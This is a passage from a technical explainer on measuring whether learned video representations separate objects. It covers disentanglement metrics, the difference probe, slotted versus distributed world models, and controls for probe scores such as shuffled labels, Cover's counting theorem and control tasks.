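- Completeness (C) is high when each factor depends on only one coordinate. For factor j, C_j = 1 + Σ_i R_ij log_L R_ij, and C is the average over factors. This is the property called compactness earlier.
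- Informativeness (I) is 1 minus the probe's prediction error, averaged over factors. With a suitably scaled squared error, it equals the average R².

D is the score closest to object separation. If a block has both a row and a column, a tester can add their importances and compute the shares by block.

For the code rotated by 30 degrees, the best linear prediction of red's position is 0.87 times the first coordinate plus 0.5 times the second. The importances are therefore 0.63 and 0.37 for red and the reverse for blue, which gives D = 0.05. Even a rotation of 10 degrees brings D down to 0.39. The table compares D with the other scores, assuming independent and equally spread positions, large batches and a linear probe for DCI.

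| Code | Difference probe | Majority vote | D | I |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| five blocks in two coordinates | 100% | 40% | 0.08 | 0.40 |
| green block missing | 100% | 67% | 1 or 0.42 | 0.67 |
| rotated by 45 degrees | 50% | 50% | 0 | 1 |
| rotated by 30 degrees | 100% | 100% | 0.05 | 1 |
| r + b, with red moving further | 100% | 50% | 0 | 0.50 |

The missing block has two values for D because D depends on whether the software scales each factor's importances to add up to 1. Nothing in the code predicts green's position, so green's importances are close to zero. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus and colleagues, 2026) proves that a missing factor then drops out of the weighted averages, which leaves both D and C perfect. But scaling the importances also magnifies any noise the probe fitted for green. If that noise is split evenly between the two coordinates, D falls to 0.42.

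Informativeness is the most useful column for interpreting a difference probe. It is well below 1 for the three codes that lack information about the blocks, and it is 1 for both rotated codes. A high probe score with low informativeness suggests that the probe is recognising changes even though the code doesn't record positions. The reverse suggests that the code does record positions, but along directions that get mixed up when absolute values are taken. Eastwood and colleagues similarly point out that a linear probe can recover every factor perfectly from a linearly mixed code whose D is zero.

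Eastwood and colleagues prove that if D, C and I are all 1, the probe is linear, and the code has exactly as many coordinates as there are factors, the code is the list of factors, apart from order, sign and scale. That's a much stronger conclusion than any accuracy on |Δ| can support, but few trained models will meet these conditions.

Their paper also adds a score called explicitness, which is high when a simple probe does nearly as well as a complex one. Explicitness tends to rise with the length of the code. For autoencoders trained on pictures of a robotic arm, it rose from 0.71 with 7 coordinates to 0.90 with 100. Eastwood and colleagues point out that a linear probe on a longer code has more parameters. A difference probe also has more parameters on a model with 500 coordinates than on one with 50, which gives the longer code an advantage in comparisons even if it separates objects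 no better.

### Slot identifiability

Brady and colleagues proposed a measure in 2023 that applies to objects directly. As Saanum and colleagues describe it, an invertible function must link each object to exactly one slot in the code. A slot that stores a block's column but not its row fails, because the block can't be fully recovered from it. A slot for the red block also fails if it changes when the blue block moves, because its contents then depend on more than the red block.

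All four codes fail if each coordinate counts as a slot. A code with two coordinates has too few slots for five blocks, the missing green block has no slot, and r + b puts two blocks in one slot. In the code rotated by 45 degrees, neither coordinate alone determines either block's position, but the same code passes if the tester uses the two diagonal directions as slots instead.

The measure is difficult to apply to a distributed code because such a code has no slots until someone chooses them. Saanum and colleagues present the difference probe as a related test that works for models in general, including those that can't turn codes back into pictures. The probe doesn't require a choice of slots, but it still depends on the choice of coordinates.

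Later work has tried to remove that dependence from older metrics. *Disentanglement Analysis in Deep Latent Variable Models Matching Aggregate Posterior Distributions* (2025) estimates a direction in the code for each factor and computes a version of the majority vote along those directions. This should score a rotated code more fairly. When red is still and blue moves, the 45-degree code changes along blue's diagonal but not along red's.

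### How far disentanglement metrics agree

Kim and Mnih compared their new score with the β-VAE metric and found a rank correlation of 0.44. They call this fairly high, but two metrics with that correlation can still rank many models differently.

Locatello and colleagues ran a much larger comparison, with more than 14,000 models, six training methods, eight datasets and seven measures. Most measures correlated strongly on the 2D shapes and two variants of them, but only mildly on the other datasets. The β-VAE metric and the majority vote agreed particularly well, as did D and the mutual information gap (MIG), which measures how much more one coordinate reveals about a factor than the next best coordinate.

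Even D and MIG can rank the same models in opposite orders. Locatello and colleagues show two models of 3D scenes that look about equally disentangled when you vary one coordinate at a time. One has a MIG of 0.66 and a D of 0.77, while the other has a MIG of 0.33 and a D of 0.94. A likely reason is that MIG measures compactness, so it falls when a factor is spread over several coordinates but not when several factors share one coordinate. D does the reverse, which makes it more relevant to whether a model keeps objects apart.

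The same split appears in *A Multi-Level Causal Intervention Framework for Mechanistic Interpretability in Variational Autoencoders* (2025), which scored several models on 3D shapes. The DIP-VAE-II model scored highest on DCI (0.867) and the majority vote (0.996), but a β-VAE scored highest on MIG (0.169) and on SAP (0.224), which Locatello and colleagues also class as a measure of compactness.

These disagreements affect which model a researcher would choose. Locatello and colleagues picked training settings by their score in one run, then compared them with randomly chosen settings in another run on the same dataset. The picked settings did at least as well in 82% of trials when they used the same metric for both runs, but in only 62% when they used a different metric for the second. The metrics disagree partly because they estimate the link between coordinates and factors differently.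 Replacing boosted trees with mutual information could change the ranking of models even with the rest of the calculation unchanged.

One of the seven measures, the interventional robustness score, changes factors and measures how much the rest of the code moves, so its approach is the closest to that of a difference probe. It correlated only weakly with the metrics that hold a factor fixed, despite the theoretical link between the two approaches. Locatello and colleagues suspect this is because of how the score is calculated. Either way, a model's β-VAE score is a poor substitute for running the difference probe.

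### Doubts about the metrics themselves

Joshi and colleagues tested metrics on synthetic codes, built directly from the factors by a known formula, because metrics can agree with each other and still be wrong. No encoder is trained, so any error in a score comes from the metric. They concentrated on D, R² and the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), which pairs each factor with one coordinate and averages the absolute correlations. MCC was the most common metric in their review of 62 papers on recovering hidden factors, appearing in 25 of them, compared with 9 for R² and 2 for DCI.

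MCC can be high for a mixed code that D scores harshly. The code rotated by 30 degrees has a D of 0.05 but an MCC of 0.87. Correlation between the factors inflates MCC further. If the two blocks' positions had a correlation of 0.9, the same code's MCC would rise to 0.94 with no change to the encoder. Joshi and colleagues prove that MCC approaches 1 for a mixed code as the correlation becomes extreme. This matters for video, where objects often move together.

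MCC also gives high scores to noise when the code is long and the sample small, because the best of many random correlations can be large. With half as many coordinates as samples, and as many factors as coordinates, random numbers scored 0.83. Joshi and colleagues consider MCC unreliable once the number of coordinates exceeds about a tenth of the number of samples. R² stayed near zero for random codes throughout, and was also the most reliable metric when factors were correlated. But R² can be just as high for a rotated code as for a separated one, so it can support the claim that the positions are readable but not that the blocks are separate.

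D can be too high in long codes. It should have stayed low when every coordinate was a linear mixture of the factors, but it rose from about 0.42 with 1.5 coordinates per factor to about 0.80 with 10. Saanum and colleagues' distributed models have five coordinates per factor on the five blocks, so a high D would be weak evidence that such a model represents the blocks separately.

Joshi and colleagues recommend using several measures on codes that are longer than the list of factors, and computing each measure on a random code of the same length and sample size. Their experiments cover only constructed codes, and it is still unknown how often trained encoders have these problems.

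## What the test found in models trained on video

Saanum and colleagues introduced the difference probe in October 2024 to test whether a model without slots can learn to separate objects just from videos of them moving. They trained four kinds of model with distributed codes on five sets of synthetic videos and compared them with two slotted models.

### The videos and the chance levels

Two of the sets come from Kipf and colleagues. One is the grid of five blocks, here called cubes, and the other is a simulation of three bodies that attract each other through gravity. Multi-dSprites is the set of four coloured shapes, which change at random. The last two sets come from Kubric, a 3D physics simulator. MOVi (simple) has 14,000 videos of the same five cubes interacting from random starting positions and velocities. MOVi-A has almost 10,000 videos, in which the objects vary in number, shape,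 mass and friction.

| Dataset | Objects | Actions supplied | Length of distributed code | Training runs | Chance level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cubes | 5 | yes | 50 | 5 | 20% |
| 3-body physics | 3 | no | 50 | 5 | 33% |
| Multi-dSprites | 4 | yes | 50 | 5 | 25% |
| MOVi (simple) | 5 | no | 500 | 3 | 20% |
| MOVi-A | varies | no | 500 | 3 | unclear |

These chance levels assume that each object is the changed one equally often. The chance level for MOVi-A is unclear because Saanum and colleagues don't explain its labels. Their slotted models had room for ten objects on MOVi-A, so the labels could be numbers from 1 to 10. Random guessing would then be right 10% of the time. Always answering "object 1" would do better, because every video has an object 1, but only videos with ten objects have an object 10. If videos contained three to ten objects equally often, and every object present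 was equally likely to change, that answer would be right 18% of the time.

If the labels were arbitrary numbers, the task would also be nearly impossible, since nothing in a picture distinguishes object 3 from object 7. The probe did much better than that on MOVi-A. So either the labels followed something visible, such as shape, or the evaluation pairs came from so few scenes that the probe could learn the numbering in each one. If the labels were shapes, there would probably be fewer of them, and a random guess would be right more often.

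### Four ways to train an encoder

The distributed models all use a convolutional encoder followed by a small network with two hidden layers. They differ in what training rewards.

- The auto-encoder rebuilds the current frame from its code.
- The sequential auto-encoder predicts the next frame's code and rebuilds the next frame from that prediction.
- The contrastive representation learner (CRL) gives a frame and a randomly altered copy of it similar codes, and keeps altered copies of other frames at a distance.
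- The contrastive world model (CWM) predicts the next frame's code and keeps the prediction away from the codes of other frames.

For one step of video, the CWM minimises

‖z_t+1 − d(z_t, a_t)‖² + max(0, λ − ‖z⁻ − d(z_t, a_t)‖²).

Here d is the network that predicts the next code, a_t is the action (if the dataset has actions), z⁻ is the code of some other frame, and λ is a margin. The first term rewards accurate predictions. With that term alone, the encoder could make every prediction correct by giving every frame the same code, which would be useless. The second term prevents this by penalising predictions that are too close to z⁻.

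Saanum and colleagues suspected that next-state prediction would encourage a model to separate objects, even though this loss doesn't refer to them, because how things move gives clues about which parts of a picture belong together.

### Scores with and without next-state prediction

| Model | Predicts the next state | Accuracy of the difference probe |
|---|---|---|
| CWM | yes | close to 100% on cubes and 3-body physics, around 70% on the harder sets |
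| CRL | no | close to chance |
| sequential auto-encoder | yes | generally below the CWM on cubes and 3-body physics; rises steadily with more data on four of the five sets |
| auto-encoder | no | tends to be lower than the sequential version; rises steadily with more data only on Multi-dSprites |
| untrained encoder | no | slightly above chance |

The CWM's scores are for the largest training sets. Saanum and colleagues also trained on smaller portions of each dataset, and the CWM's codes became more separable with more data.

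A score of 70% is well above chance, but it means the probe picks the wrong object in three pairs out of ten. On a scale where guessing scores 0 and a perfect probe scores 1, it is only about 0.6. Saanum and colleagues say that in the harder sets, several objects move and interact at once. That can't be the whole reason for the lower scores, because all three bodies in the gravity simulation also move at once. The sprites change in more ways than the blocks do, and the MOVi scenes are harder to render and encode, so either of these could matter too.

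The gap between the CWM and the untrained encoder is the most convincing of these results. Both have the same encoder design and were tested with the same probe, so the difference must come from training. It's less certain which part of training caused it.

The CWM and the CRL differ in more than next-state prediction. The CRL learns to give a frame and its altered copy the same code. If the alterations include shifting or cropping the picture, as they often do in this kind of training, the CRL learns to ignore the small movements that the difference probe has to detect. Its near-chance score may therefore be partly due to the altered copies. The two auto-encoders make a fairer comparison because neither uses altered copies. Prediction helped there too, though less consistently.

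The actions may also have given the CWM a considerable hint about objects, which it is supposed to discover without labels. In the data of Kipf and colleagues, each action is aimed at one block, and the action's format identifies that block. If the CWM received actions in a similar form, its predictor had to learn what "push the red block up" does to the code, so training included information about which block was about to move. The encoder never receives the action, but it is trained together with a predictor that does. The hint can't be essential, though, since the CWM also scored close to 100% on the gravity simulation, which has no actions.

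The auto-encoders also show that a low score needn't mean a code lacks information. On the MOVi videos, the plain auto-encoder reconstructed new arrangements of objects better than the sequential one, despite substantially lower probe scores. To reconstruct those scenes well, its code must have recorded roughly where the objects were.

### Prediction without slots

Saanum and colleagues compared the CWM with C-SWM, the slotted model of Kipf and colleagues, by how well each predicts the future. Starting from real frames, each model predicted ten steps ahead on the simpler datasets and three on MOVi, with no further frames as input. A prediction counted as correct if the closest code among those of the final frames from 1,000 test trajectories belonged to the right frame. Guessing would succeed 0.1% of the time. The CWM was competitive with C-SWM on all five datasets and sometimes better.

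Kipf and colleagues had found the opposite when they removed the slots from their own model. On a version of the grid world with flat shapes, the model without slots picked the right frame 54.5% of the time after one step and 24.1% after ten, while the model with slots stayed at 99.9% or higher. But the one-step result without slots had a standard error of 18 points over four runs, so some runs must have done far better than others. The two studies used different encoders for their models without slots, and neither shows which difference between them mattered. Slots may make this kind of training more reliable without being necessary for it.

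A model can also score well on the ranking test even if its code omits an object. Suppose a code recorded the positions of only three of the five blocks. Three blocks have 25 × 24 × 23 = 13,800 possible arrangements, so the chance that any of the other 999 final frames has the same arrangement of those three is only about 7%. The model could identify most final frames without the positions of the other two blocks. A difference probe would be more likely to reveal the problem, since such a code can score at most 80% on it.

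The distributed auto-encoders were compared with Slot Attention, a slotted model, on how closely their reconstructions of new scenes resembled the originals. Slot Attention had a small advantage on the MOVi videos, but this advantage shrank as the distributed models were trained on more data.

### How the codes overlap

A model can score high on the difference probe even if objects share coordinates, so Saanum and colleagues used a separate test for sharing. They took 300 pairs of frames in which one object changed in one way, computed |Δ| for each pair, and measured the cosine similarity between every two of these vectors. They then sorted the results twice, first by which object had changed and then by which action had changed it.

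Two made-up codes for a red and a blue block show what this can reveal. In the slotted code, each block has two coordinates of its own, each a mix of its row and column. (C-SWM's slots do this too, and Kipf and colleagues found that the slots matched the true grid except for a random rotation or reflection.) The shared code consists of red's column plus its row, blue's column plus its row, the sum of the two columns, and the sum of the two rows.

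| Push | Absolute difference in the slotted code | Absolute difference in the shared code |
|---|---|---|
| red sideways | (0.87, 0.5, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 1, 0) |
| red up | (0.5, 0.87, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0, 1) |
| blue sideways | (0, 0, 0.87, 0.5) | (0, 1, 1, 0) |
| blue up | (0, 0, 0.5, 0.87) | (0, 1, 0, 1) |

In the slotted code, two different pushes of the same block have a similarity of 0.87, and the same push of two different blocks has a similarity of 0. In the shared code, both similarities are 0.5. A difference probe would score 100% on either code.

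When sorted by object, the similarities formed five clusters for the cubes and four for the sprites in both trained models, C-SWM and the CWM, though the sprite clusters were fainter in the CWM. Sorting by action also showed clusters in both models, but they were stronger in the CWM. Vectors for the same object were much more alike than vectors for the same action in C-SWM, but only slightly more alike in the CWM.

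This is good evidence that the CWM's objects share coordinates. The entries of |Δ| can't be negative, so two of these vectors have a similarity above zero only if some coordinate changes in both. The objects' codes also never became fully disjoint, but this is less informative on its own, because a little noise in every coordinate would be enough to cause it. The comparison with C-SWM suggests that the overlap is substantial.

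### Alignment with slotted codes

Saanum and colleagues also tested whether frames with similar codes in one kind of model had similar codes in the other. They computed the distances between the codes of all pairs of frames in each model, then correlated the two sets of distances. The correlation between the CWM and C-SWM rose with the amount of training data, and with the most data it averaged about 0.8 across the three simpler datasets. The auto-encoder's codes were much less aligned with C-SWM's, and their alignment didn't show the same rise.

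Alignment of this kind doesn't show that objects have separate coordinates. Rotating a code leaves every distance unchanged, so the two-block code aligns perfectly with a copy of itself rotated by 45 degrees, even though the difference probe fails on the rotated copy. The shared training method may also account for some of the 0.8, since the CWM and C-SWM both learn by contrastive next-state prediction and the auto-encoder doesn't.

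Saanum and colleagues also tested whether a decoder could recover the individual cubes from the CWM's code. After training the CWM on the cubes, they froze its encoder and trained a decoder with Slot Attention's architecture to redraw each frame as a sum of separate pictures. The decoder reproduced the scenes accurately and drew the cubes individually.

The code must therefore contain enough information to draw each cube. But the decoder is a trained nonlinear network with a built-in tendency to divide scenes into parts, so it may have done much of the separating itself, as a powerful probe might. Using the same decoder with an untrained encoder would help show how much of the separation came from the CWM.

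### Does sharing help generalisation?

Saanum and colleagues hypothesise that overlap is useful. If shrinking the heart and shrinking the square change the code in similar ways, a model could apply what it learned about one shape to the other. Their experiments don't test this directly. They found that the CWM represents the same action similarly across objects, and separately that it predicts new trajectories well. They didn't vary the amount of sharing while keeping everything else fixed, or check whether training runs with more sharing generalised better. A direct test would be to leave one combination, such as a shrinking heart, out of training and check whether the model predicts it.

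Slotted models can also share what they learn about actions across objects, which the similarity analysis misses. C-SWM shares weights across objects, both to encode them and to predict how they move, and Kipf and colleagues found that its map of positions and moves was nearly identical from slot to slot. A sideways push can thus have the same effect on red's slot as on blue's. In the made-up slotted code above, it changes the pushed block's two coordinates by 0.87 and 0.5 whichever block is pushed, but the cosine similarity is still zero because it compares red's coordinates only with red's, not with blue's. The low similarity by action in C-SWM is therefore weak evidence that slots prevent this kind of generalisation.

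### What the study leaves open

The study includes an untrained encoder as a baseline but doesn't report the probe's score on raw pixels or with shuffled labels. The missing pixel score matters most for interpreting the near-perfect results. On a plain background, moving a red block changes different colour channels from moving a blue one, so a linear classifier given absolute pixel differences might do very well on the cubes without any encoder. In that case, training would have preserved a distinction that was already easy to read from the pixels, which is less than discovering objects.

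All the scenes are synthetic, and four of the five sets have the same few objects throughout. Saanum and colleagues say it is unclear how far the results extend to natural video. The results also don't show what would happen with identical objects. Kipf and colleagues point out that their encoder can't tell apart several copies of the same object, because it relies on objects looking different. A probe trained to recognise "the red block" doesn't face this problem.

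Nobody appears to have published a replication, but later studies have compared slotted and undivided codes using other probes. Their results suggest that slots are less separate than the name implies.

### Probing individual slots

Donninelli and Panizon (2026), in *GOLeWM*, trained a model that uses both kinds of code. It encodes a frame as slots, combines them into a single undivided vector, and learns by predicting the next state of both the slots and the vector. One of its tasks is PushT, in which a round pusher has to move a T-shaped block to a target position. For this task, the model uses four slots of 128 numbers each and an undivided vector of 192 numbers.

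The researchers fitted linear probes to 2,800 frames and tested them on another 1,200. These were ordinary probes that predict positions from single frames, so their scores aren't comparable with the accuracy of a difference probe. In one training run, the correlations between predicted and true values were as follows.

| Code | Pusher position | Block position | Block angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| undivided vector | 0.983 | 0.992 | 0.850 |
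| all four slots joined | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.939 |
| slot focused on the pusher | 0.999 | 0.873 | 0.526 |
| slot focused on the block | 0.688 | 0.999 | 0.934 |

The joined slots did better than the undivided vector in all three training runs, mainly on the block's angle. They gave the probe 512 numbers instead of 192, which may explain part of the gap. Slots weren't necessary to read the angle well, because DINO-WM, a model without object slots, reached 0.979.

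The slot focused on the pusher also predicts the block's position quite well, and Donninelli and Panizon conclude that a slot can focus on one object while encoding information about another. A simpler possible explanation is that the pusher has to touch the block to move it, so the two are often close together and the pusher's position roughly predicts the block's.

Comparing the three training runs helps decide between these explanations. The table lists, for each run, the slot from which a linear probe best predicts the pusher.

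| Run | Pusher position, linear probe | Block position, linear probe | Block position, small neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.999 | 0.794 | 0.846 |
| 2 | 0.999 | 0.873 | 0.917 |
| 3 | 0.996 | 0.998 | 1.000 |

In run 1, the slot contains the pusher's position almost perfectly, yet even a neural network predicts the block's position from the slot with a correlation of only 0.846. The pusher's position alone therefore probably can't predict the block's position much better than that. In run 3 the correlation is 1.000, so that slot must also contain the block's position. The same training recipe thus produced one model whose pusher slot is fairly specific and another whose pusher slot describes both objects. The mixing did no obvious harm, since run 3 had the highest success rate on PushT, at 98.3%, though the three runs were close.

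Even a slot that barely changes can carry information about the objects. In the run shown in the first table, another slot, associated with the background, accounted for less than 0.01% of the variance of the joined slots. A small neural network still predicted the pusher's position from it with a correlation of 0.966 and the block's with 0.986. The linear probes did worse on this slot, at 0.676 and 0.884. The penalty on large weights may have lowered their correlations, because their inputs, unlike the network's, weren't rescaled first. Predicting an object's position from a slot doesn't establish that the slot belongs to that object.

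The difference probe avoids the problem of objects that move together by changing one object at a time, and a test for slots can do the same. For *EditCLEVR*, Gadehothur Karnam and Sathish (2026) built 20,000 pairs of pictures with three to six objects. In most pairs, a single object changes colour, material, size or shape. Each model supplies one vector per object, scaled to length 1. They measured how far each vector moved and what share of the total movement was in the changed object's vector.

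| Model | Changed object moved most | Share of movement in the changed object |
|---|---|---|
| Slot Attention | 57% | 44% |
| DINOSAUR (slots on top of DINO features) | 80% | 37% |
| DINO features, averaged within each object's true outline | 91% | 39% |

If the changed object were no different from the others, both figures would average about 24%. All three models do better than that, but more than half of the movement is in the vectors of objects that didn't change. Some of this is drift. When the researchers rendered an unchanged scene again, the DINO vectors still moved by an average of 0.24.

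The third model, DINO, is an ordinary vision network with no learned slots, so the test supplies the outlines that divide its features by object. The comparison shows that features trained without slots can respond to a change in the right object at least as reliably as learned slots do. It doesn't show that slots are useless, because the supplied outlines give DINO an advantage in finding the objects.

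A code can also move in the right place without describing the change correctly. Slot Attention kept the largest share of movement in the changed object, but linear probes on its slots recovered both the whole scene and the single change in only 1% of pairs, compared with 82% for the DINO features.

### Evidence for and against slots

Undivided codes separate objects less well when the objects are hard to tell apart. Kutluozen and colleagues found that linear probes could read each person's position from an undivided code when each person stayed in a separate lane, because the lane identified the person. In scenes with two faces, no single linear readout could reliably match attributes to faces for either of the encoders they tested. Saanum and colleagues' scenes mostly avoid this difficulty because each object has a fixed appearance.

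*Object-Centric Representations Generalize Better Compositionally with Less Compute* (Kapl et al., 2025) also found an advantage for slots. A version of the vision model DINOv2 with slots outperformed the original on unseen combinations of object properties, and the networks trained on top of it needed about four to eight times less computation. This is consistent with the CWM's good predictions, because the CWM was tested on new arrangements drawn from the same distribution as its training scenes, which is an easier test than combinations left out of training altogether.

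A compromise may be possible between reserving slots and leaving the code unconstrained. Brady et al. (2025), in *Interaction Asymmetry*, trained a flexible transformer with an added penalty on its decoder's attention weights. The transformer separated objects in synthetic pictures about as well as models with more explicit built-in assumptions about objects.

Next-state prediction may also be less generally useful than the CWM's results suggest. *Do World Models Learn Global Understanding?* (2026) studied small worlds made of states and actions, and fitted one matrix per action to map the code of each state to the code of the next. The matrices didn't extend to unseen transitions in any of the worlds after next-state training, but they did in three kinds of world after what the paper calls compositional training. These worlds had no objects to separate, so the result doesn't conflict with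 the probe scores. It suggests, though, that a model can learn to predict the next state without learning a code in which each action works the same way everywhere.

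## Baselines and controls that a score needs

A difference probe's score depends on the labels, the pictures and the classifier as well as on the encoder. A tester has to rule out the first three as explanations before crediting the encoder. Each control below reruns the probe with only one part of the test changed. The controls are in the order a tester would run them, starting with the one that takes the least work.

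### The majority-class rate

A probe may do well because one label is common. If red accounts for 40% of the pairs and the other four blocks for 15% each, a classifier that always predicts "red" scores 40%, twice the rate for random guessing. Such imbalances arise easily in the grid world because the tester has to drop every push that fails, which leaves fewer pairs for a block that often sits in a corner.

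The tester can draw the same number of pairs for each object, or report balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for each object. A probe that always answers "red" gets 100% on red and 0% on the other four objects, so its balanced accuracy is 20%.

Small test sets also make it harder to distinguish a probe's score from chance. With 200 test pairs and five equally common labels, random guessing averages 20% with a standard error of 2.8 points, so it will usually score between 14% and 26%. A score of 25% on that test set therefore doesn't show that the probe does better than guessing.

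### Shuffled labels

The next control shuffles the labels at random across all the pairs, leaves every |Δ| unchanged, and repeats the whole procedure, including the choice of λ. Held-out accuracy should fall to chance. If it doesn't, there is probably a mistake in the procedure, such as choosing λ by its score on the test pairs.

Repeating the shuffle many times gives a p-value. If 4 out of 999 shuffles score at least as high as the real labels, then p = (4 + 1)/(999 + 1) = 0.005. The probe should be refitted for every shuffle. In *Excess Separability*, Braun (2026) compared ways of testing whether a probe on a language model could detect benchmark questions that had leaked into its training data. In simulations with no leak, a test that resampled the questions but kept the fitted probe fixed gave false alarms up to 9% of the time, while a shuffling test that refitted the probe gave them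 2% of the time.

Shuffling labels pair by pair can't reveal near-copies that appear in both the training and held-out sets, because each copy gets its own random label. A second control can detect them by assigning the same random label to all pairs that start from the same frame. If the probe can then predict the labels of held-out pairs, it is recognising the frames.

### How many labellings a flat boundary can fit

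Accuracy on the training pairs may stay high even after shuffling, and there is an exact count that explains why. Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, counted the ways of dividing N points into two classes that a flat boundary through the origin can separate. The result is usually cited from his 1965 paper. In d dimensions the number is

C(N, d) = 2 × [(N−1 choose 0) + (N−1 choose 1) + … + (N−1 choose d−1)].

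A boundary with a threshold doesn't have to pass through the origin. The threshold counts as one extra dimension, so a code of 50 numbers has d = 51.

*Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)* (Orhan, 2014) derives the formula by adding one point at a time. Every separable labelling of the old points extends to the new point in at least one way. It extends in two ways if some separating boundary passes through the new point, since tilting that boundary slightly can put the point on either side. Forcing the boundary through a given point removes one dimension, so C(N, d−1) labellings extend in two ways. So C(N+1, d) = C(N, d) + C(N, d−1), and repeating this step gives the sum.

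The four arrangements of two blocks in two columns, described earlier, give a quick check of the count. There d = 3, so 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 of the 16 possible labellings are linearly separable. The other two are "same column" and its reverse.

With 51 points and d = 51, the sum contains every term from (50 choose 0) to (50 choose 50). These add up to 2⁵⁰, so the count is 2⁵¹, which is all possible labellings. With 102 points and the same d, the sum contains the first 51 of the 102 terms from (101 choose 0) to (101 choose 101). The terms are symmetrical, so these add up to half of 2¹⁰¹, or 2¹⁰⁰. The count is therefore 2¹⁰¹, which is half of all possible labellings.

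| Training pairs, 50-number code with a threshold | Share of two-class labellings that a flat boundary separates |
|---|---|
| 51 | 100% |
| 80 | 99% |
| 102 | 50% |
| 125 | about 2% |
| 150 | less than 0.01% |

The count assumes that the points are in general position, which here means that no 51 of them lie on one flat boundary. Real codes may have more structure, which would lower the count. For a code of 500 numbers, the halfway point is at 1,002 pairs.

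Cover also calculated the probability that a new point is ambiguous, meaning that some boundaries that separate the training set put it in the first class and others put it in the second. If all separable labellings are equally likely, this probability is C(N, d−1)/C(N, d). For the 50-number code, a perfect fit to 102 training pairs would leave 84% of new pairs ambiguous on average. The figure falls to 11% with 500 training pairs and 5% with 1,000.

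Held-out accuracy guards against this kind of fit. If the labels have no relation to the codes, a boundary that happens to separate the training pairs does no better than chance on new ones. But held-out accuracy does not guard against surface cues. If the red block is always larger than the others, it is larger in the test pairs too, and a probe that has learned "large change means red" will classify both training and test pairs correctly. The remaining controls mostly address surface cues.

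### Control tasks and selectivity

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduces a harder version of label shuffling. It studies ELMo, a language model from 2018, with probes that predict each word's part of speech, such as noun or verb. The control task gives every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and uses that label wherever the word occurs. The labels are meaningless but consistent, so a probe can predict them on new sentences by memorising which word got which label.

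They call the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task the probe's selectivity.

| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| linear, weight matrix limited to rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| small neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| small neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

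All four probes do about equally well on the real task, but the large network can learn almost any labelling of the vocabulary, so its 97.3% is weaker evidence about ELMo. Even the linear probe memorises a lot. Dropout, which restrains a network by switching off random units during training, didn't consistently help.

A control task for the difference probe needs something to label at random in place of the word. One candidate is the move, defined by which block moved and between which two neighbouring cells. The definition leaves out direction because a move and its reverse give the same |Δ|. The 5 × 5 grid has 40 pairs of neighbouring cells, so five blocks have 200 such moves. The tester gives each move a random label from one to five, and every pair of frames that shows the move gets that label.

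Two made-up codes show what the control adds. The first stores each block's row and column in separate coordinates. All sideways moves of the red block then change the code in the same way, as do all its vertical moves, so the 200 moves produce only 10 different vectors. On the control task, a probe can do no better than pick the most common random label for each vector, which is right a little over 30% of the time. The second code has 500 coordinates, and each of the 200 moves changes it in its own unrelated way. By Cover's count, a linear probe can fit any labelling of 200 such vectors. Both codes score 100% on the real task, but selectivity is about 70 points for the first and zero for the second, where the probe fits random labels as well as real ones.

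The example also shows that selectivity depends on the code as well as the probe, though the control task was meant to measure only the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) ran into this problem with a probe that extracts information by prompting the model. The probe reached 74.48% on the control task, which made it the least selective of those compared, although other evidence in the paper pointed the other way. The paper's explanation is that random labels don't guarantee that the representation lacks the information for the control task. If the word is easy to read from the code, the random labels are easy to predict.

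Selectivity can be useful for comparing codes. Hewitt and Liang found that a linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). They suggest that probes on the first layer may get some of their accuracy from recognising words.

Control tasks are still in use. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), an overview of interpretability research, presents selectivity as a baseline for probes. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) applies the original design to part-of-speech labels.

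### The dispute over simple probes

Selectivity favours probes that are bad at memorising, and not everyone agrees that this is a virtue. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue that a tester should always use the most accurate probe available. They treat probing as an estimate of mutual information, the number of bits that a code R reveals about a label T. For any probe,

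I(T; R) ≥ H(T) − (the probe's average loss in bits),

where H(T) is the uncertainty about the label before anyone looks at the code. With five equally common blocks, H(T) is 2.32 bits. A probe with an average loss of 0.5 bits shows that the code holds at least 1.82 bits about which block moved. A better probe raises that lower bound, so there is no reason to hold it back. They also object to penalising memorisation, since knowing a language includes having memorised its words.

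Pimentel and colleagues point out that their argument has an awkward consequence. If a model gives every sentence a different code, the code holds exactly as much information as the sentence, so a perfect probe would reveal something about language but nothing about the model. Likewise, if an encoder gives each arrangement of blocks its own code, its codes hold complete information about which block moved, whether or not the encoder was trained. Encoders differ in how easy this information is to extract, and Pimentel and colleagues recommend that future work define ease of extraction precisely.

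Simplicity can't be the only criterion either. In *Pareto Probing*, Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) show that if only the probe's simplicity matters, the best code for parts of speech is a list of zeros with a single 1 marking which word it is. This code beats the language model BERT even though it contains nothing about the sentence. They propose plotting accuracy against complexity instead of choosing one probe. One of their complexity measures is the probe's training accuracy on shuffled labels, which a tester can compute for a difference probe at each value of λ.

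Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, combine the two criteria in one number. They imagine a sender who has the codes and the labels and must send the labels, in as few bits as possible, to a receiver who has only the codes. In their online version, the sender transmits the first batch of labels without a model. Both people then train the same probe on that batch and use its predictions to compress the next one. They repeat this for each later batch, retraining on all the labels sent so far. A label compressed this way takes −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the probe gave it, so a label predicted correctly with high confidence takes almost none.

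Here is an invented example with 1,000 pairs and five blocks, in which two encoders end up almost equally good.

| Pairs sent | Bits per label, encoder A | Bits per label, encoder B |
|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 2.32 | 2.32 |
| 101–200 | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| 201–400 | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| 401–1,000 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Total bits | 592 | 892 |

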